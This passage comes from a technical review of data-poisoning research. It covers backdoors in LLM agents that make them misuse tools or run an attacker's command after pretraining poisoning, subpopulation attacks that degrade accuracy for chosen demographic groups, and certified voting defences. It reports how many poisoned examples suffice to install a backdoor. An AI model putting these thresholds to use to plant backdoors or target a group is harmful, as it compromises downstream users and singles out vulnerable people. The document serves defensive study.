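Two studies from autumn 2026 tested more dangerous behaviour and found that installing it took more poisoned examples. *SilentCall* (2026) studied backdoors that make an AI agent use its software tools in hidden ways. Across 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data. But no run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, even when nearly half of the data was poisoned, and runs commonly succeeded only with about 1,000 or more. Clean data still affected how well the backdoor stayed hidden. When there was at least as much clean data as poison, 31 of the 36 backdoored models misbehaved on at most 2% of prompts without the trigger.

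Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether poisoning only the pretraining text could make agents run an attacker's command even after clean post-training. With 0.1% of the text poisoned, a 4-billion-parameter agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts with the more effective of two triggers, and on 10.5% with the other. It almost never ran the command without a trigger, and its scores on ordinary tests were normal.

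With 2,500 poisoned documents, the less effective trigger worked on 1.4% of prompts, again counting a prompt if any of 32 attempts succeeded. This figure comes from a single training run, and Hu and colleagues did not test the more effective trigger at that level. The 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 in the 250 documents of the gibberish attack. So a backdoor can survive clean post-training, but there is no evidence yet that 250 documents are enough for a harmful backdoor. Larger models were more vulnerable in every configuration, so tests at this size may underestimate the risk.

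*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) offers a partial explanation. It studies the trade-off between the fraction of poisoned examples and the strength of the trigger, which is how far the trigger shifts an input. An attacker who uses one-hundredth as many poisoned examples needs a trigger 10 times as strong if the model's features are fixed before training, but only 3.2 times as strong if the model learns its features. In both cases, accuracy on clean data stays almost the same.

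This result matters for the filter because the poison adds about πα² to the variance along the trigger's direction. With fixed features, a successful attack must keep that product constant, so the filter can detect it given enough data. With learned features, the product can shrink as π does, and a successful attack with a hundredth as many poisoned examples adds only a tenth as much variance.

The exact theory covers a single artificial neuron trained on Gaussian data, but learned features also let weaker triggers work in tests with a neural network on three image datasets. The theory does not fully explain why the number of poisoned documents needed for an attack stays constant as clean data grows. Under the theory, an attacker with the same number of poisoned examples would still need a trigger about twice as strong if there were 20 times as much clean data.

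### Harming one group

A backdoor requires the attacker to insert a trigger into an input or wait for one to occur. A subpopulation attack needs no trigger and makes the model fail on a chosen group of ordinary inputs, such as data about people of a certain age and occupation, while it works normally on all others. *Fragile Giants* (2024) places subpopulation attacks between attacks on overall accuracy and attacks on specific known inputs, because the attacker targets a type of input and need not know the individual cases in advance.

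Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) introduced these attacks in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*. Their simplest version adds examples that resemble the group but have the wrong label. In one experiment, they divided the CIFAR-10 images into 100 groups and attacked each group separately, adding about as many poisoned images as it had genuine ones. The five worst-hit groups each received about 180 poisoned images, and their accuracy fell by an average of 62 percentage points. Accuracy on all other images fell by about 1.3 points.

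On census data, the highest of three poisoning levels reduced accuracy for Black women who were high-school graduates from 91.4% to 76.7%. Some groups are much harder to attack than others. The poisoning level that lowered accuracy by 62 points for the CIFAR-10 groups lowered it by only 13 points for the five worst-hit groups in film-review data. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) found that susceptibility still varied widely among groups in the census data, even with stronger attacks.

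Jagielski and colleagues also proved that some learners cannot resist such attacks. Suppose n training examples come from k separate groups and the learner labels each group based on that group's examples. Then an attacker needs at most n/k poisoned examples to make the learner return a different model more than half of the time. With a million examples in 10,000 groups, 100 poisoned examples are enough.

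In this example, the poison is only 0.01% of the whole dataset, but it can be half of the examples in one group. No estimator works once half of its data is false, so a guarantee based on the overall fraction does not protect that group. This limit may not apply if the learner also uses data from other groups to label this one, or if the analyst has trusted examples from the group.

Jagielski and colleagues tested SEVER on a face-recognition task and called its results inconsistent. It seems to have given partial protection. Across four groups and three poisoning levels, the attack lowered accuracy by an average of 22 points without a defence and 10 points with SEVER. In the worst case, SEVER reduced the loss from 48 points to 17, but in another the loss rose from 12 to 13. The conditions were favourable because SEVER was given the exact number of poisoned examples and training changed only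 the last layer of the network.

### Losing rare but genuine data

Even without an attacker, filters can also cause the harm that a subpopulation attacker wants. Suppose a million clean points include a minority of 10,000 whose mean lies 5 standard deviations from the mean of the other points along some direction. The minority raises the variance in that direction to about 1.25. If the analyst has set ε to 1%, this exceeds the published stopping limit of 1.14, so the filter starts removing points. Removing the highest-scoring 1% would delete about 94% of the minority.

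The mean would move by only about 0.05, so an analyst checking the mean would find nothing wrong. But a model trained on the remaining data would have about 600 examples of the minority instead of 10,000. If the genuine examples in that direction carry a different label from the rest, the model may never learn that difference.

Most of the tests described so far measure overall accuracy, which would hardly change if a small group lost nearly all its examples. Jagielski and colleagues measured how much data two backdoor defences removed under subpopulation attacks. One, activation clustering, groups the training examples by their representations and discards suspicious clusters. On the face data, it found every poisoned example but removed 25.7% of the training set, nearly all of it genuine. Accuracy outside the targeted group fell by 3.8 points, and the defence reduced the targeted group's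 accuracy loss only from 22 points to 19.

On film reviews, Spectral Signatures removed 15% of the training set but only 13.3% of the poison, no better than removing examples at random. These figures don't show whether some groups lost more genuine examples than others, which an analyst would need to know before trusting the filtered data.

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, analysed a related trade-off in a regression model where rare, extreme examples carry useful information. Capping extreme values limits the influence of any single example. Lowering the cap reduces the poison's effect but also discards more information from rare clean examples.

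Small amounts of poison typically raise the loss on clean data in proportion to ε², where ε is the poisoned fraction, if the data is thin-tailed and there is no cap. With heavy-tailed data, the loss can rise much faster, even at the best cap. For one moderately heavy tail and plentiful data, the increase is proportional to ε^(4/3). Ignoring constants, 1% poison then raises the loss by about 0.002, compared with 0.0001 in the thin-tailed case.

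### Certifying single predictions

Some defences give guarantees for individual predictions instead of averages. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training set into k separate parts, trains one classifier on each, and combines their predictions by vote. An example's content alone determines which part it goes into, so adding or deleting an example changes only one part and therefore at most one vote.

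Suppose 1,000 classifiers vote on an email, with 620 for "spam" and 380 for "legitimate", a lead of 240 votes. Adding or deleting a training example can move at most one vote from "spam" to "legitimate", which reduces the lead by 2. After any 119 changes, the lead is still at least 2, so the answer remains "spam". Replacing an example counts as two changes, a deletion and an addition.

This certificate requires no assumptions about the clean data and does not depend on finding the poisoned examples. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), it also applies to backdoors, provided that the trigger would not fool classifiers trained on clean data.

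The drawback is that each classifier is trained on only a small part of the data. The table shows Levine and Feizi's results for handwritten digits (MNIST), photographs (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs. The certified number is the largest number of changes for which at least half of the test images are both correctly classified and certified. We calculated the total training times from their times per classifier on one graphics processor.

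| Dataset | Training images | Classifiers | Accuracy of the vote | Certified changes | Total training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 | 6.6 hours |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 | 13.5 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 | 1.2 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 | 2.4 hours |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 50 | 89.2% | 20 | 2.2 hours |

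The method works well on digits because they are easy to learn from a few examples. On CIFAR-10, protecting against nine changes leaves its accuracy more than 20 percentage points below the 92% to 93% that ordinary networks reached in the backdoor experiments. Using more classifiers raises the largest possible certificate, k/2, but makes each classifier worse.

The results are far better if the attacker can change only labels, because every classifier can then learn features from all the images without their labels and take labels only from its own part of the data. With 1,000 classifiers, Levine and Feizi reached 89.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and certified half of the test images against 392 changed labels.

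A similar vote among language models would require about 500 models, all in agreement, to guarantee an answer against 250 added documents. If they shared the 260 billion tokens used for the largest model in the 250-document study, each would get 520 million, enough for a model of only 26 million parameters at the same ratio of tokens to parameters. The theorem also covers only a choice among fixed labels, so a guarantee for free-form text would require a further argument.

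Later methods change how the classifiers share the data. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) lets several classifiers reuse the same examples, in a structured way that limits how many votes each one can affect. Bagging trains classifiers on random subsets and gives guarantees that hold with high probability.

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs m clean examples to get a prediction right, it can tolerate only about n/m poisoned examples in a training set of n. If this is true, voting among classifiers that learn from as few examples as possible is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

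Voting does not solve the problem of rare groups either. If a group has 250 genuine examples and the analyst trains 500 classifiers, at least half of the classifiers see no example from it. Those classifiers may vote wrongly about the group even without an attack.

### Why the two kinds of guarantee have no common scale

Levine and Feizi contrast their certificates with guarantees about average performance, including SEVER's. They put Steinhardt, Koh and Liang's *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017) in the second group because the guarantee it calls "certified" is about overall accuracy. That guarantee assumes that the test data resembles the clean training data, and it does not apply to any particular input.

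Which kind of guarantee is stronger depends on the attack. If an attacker adds 500 images to the CIFAR-10 training set, about 1% of the data, a vote among 50 classifiers guarantees nothing, because it can certify at most 25 changes. SEVER's theorem still limits the gradient of the average loss, if the clean data meets its assumptions. If the attacker instead adds nine images aimed at one photograph, a vote may certify the prediction for that photograph, which SEVER's theorem does not cover.

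A certificate shows that the vote would have been the same without the poison, but the vote may still be wrong, as it was for 30% of the CIFAR-10 test images with 50 classifiers. SEVER's theorem instead compares the model with the best one for the clean distribution, but only on average.

*RPP* (2026) offers another kind of guarantee. It certifies that the defender will detect a poisoned example if its trigger is larger than a certain size. That size depends on the example and the model, so the guarantee cannot be converted into a number of harmless training examples or a bound on average loss.

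An analyst can combine voting with SEVER and keep the certificate valid by running SEVER separately within each part of the dataset, with fixed random choices. Each poisoned example then still affects only one vote. If she filters the whole dataset before dividing it, the certificate is no longer valid, because one poisoned example can change which others the filter removes and so affect many classifiers.

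But filtering is much less sensitive when the parts are small. Dividing a million points in 1,000 dimensions into 500 parts leaves 2,000 points in each, and sampling noise alone raises the top eigenvalue of clean data to about 2.9. A single poisoned point in one part would have to lie about 38 standard deviations from the mean to be detectable from the top eigenvalue.
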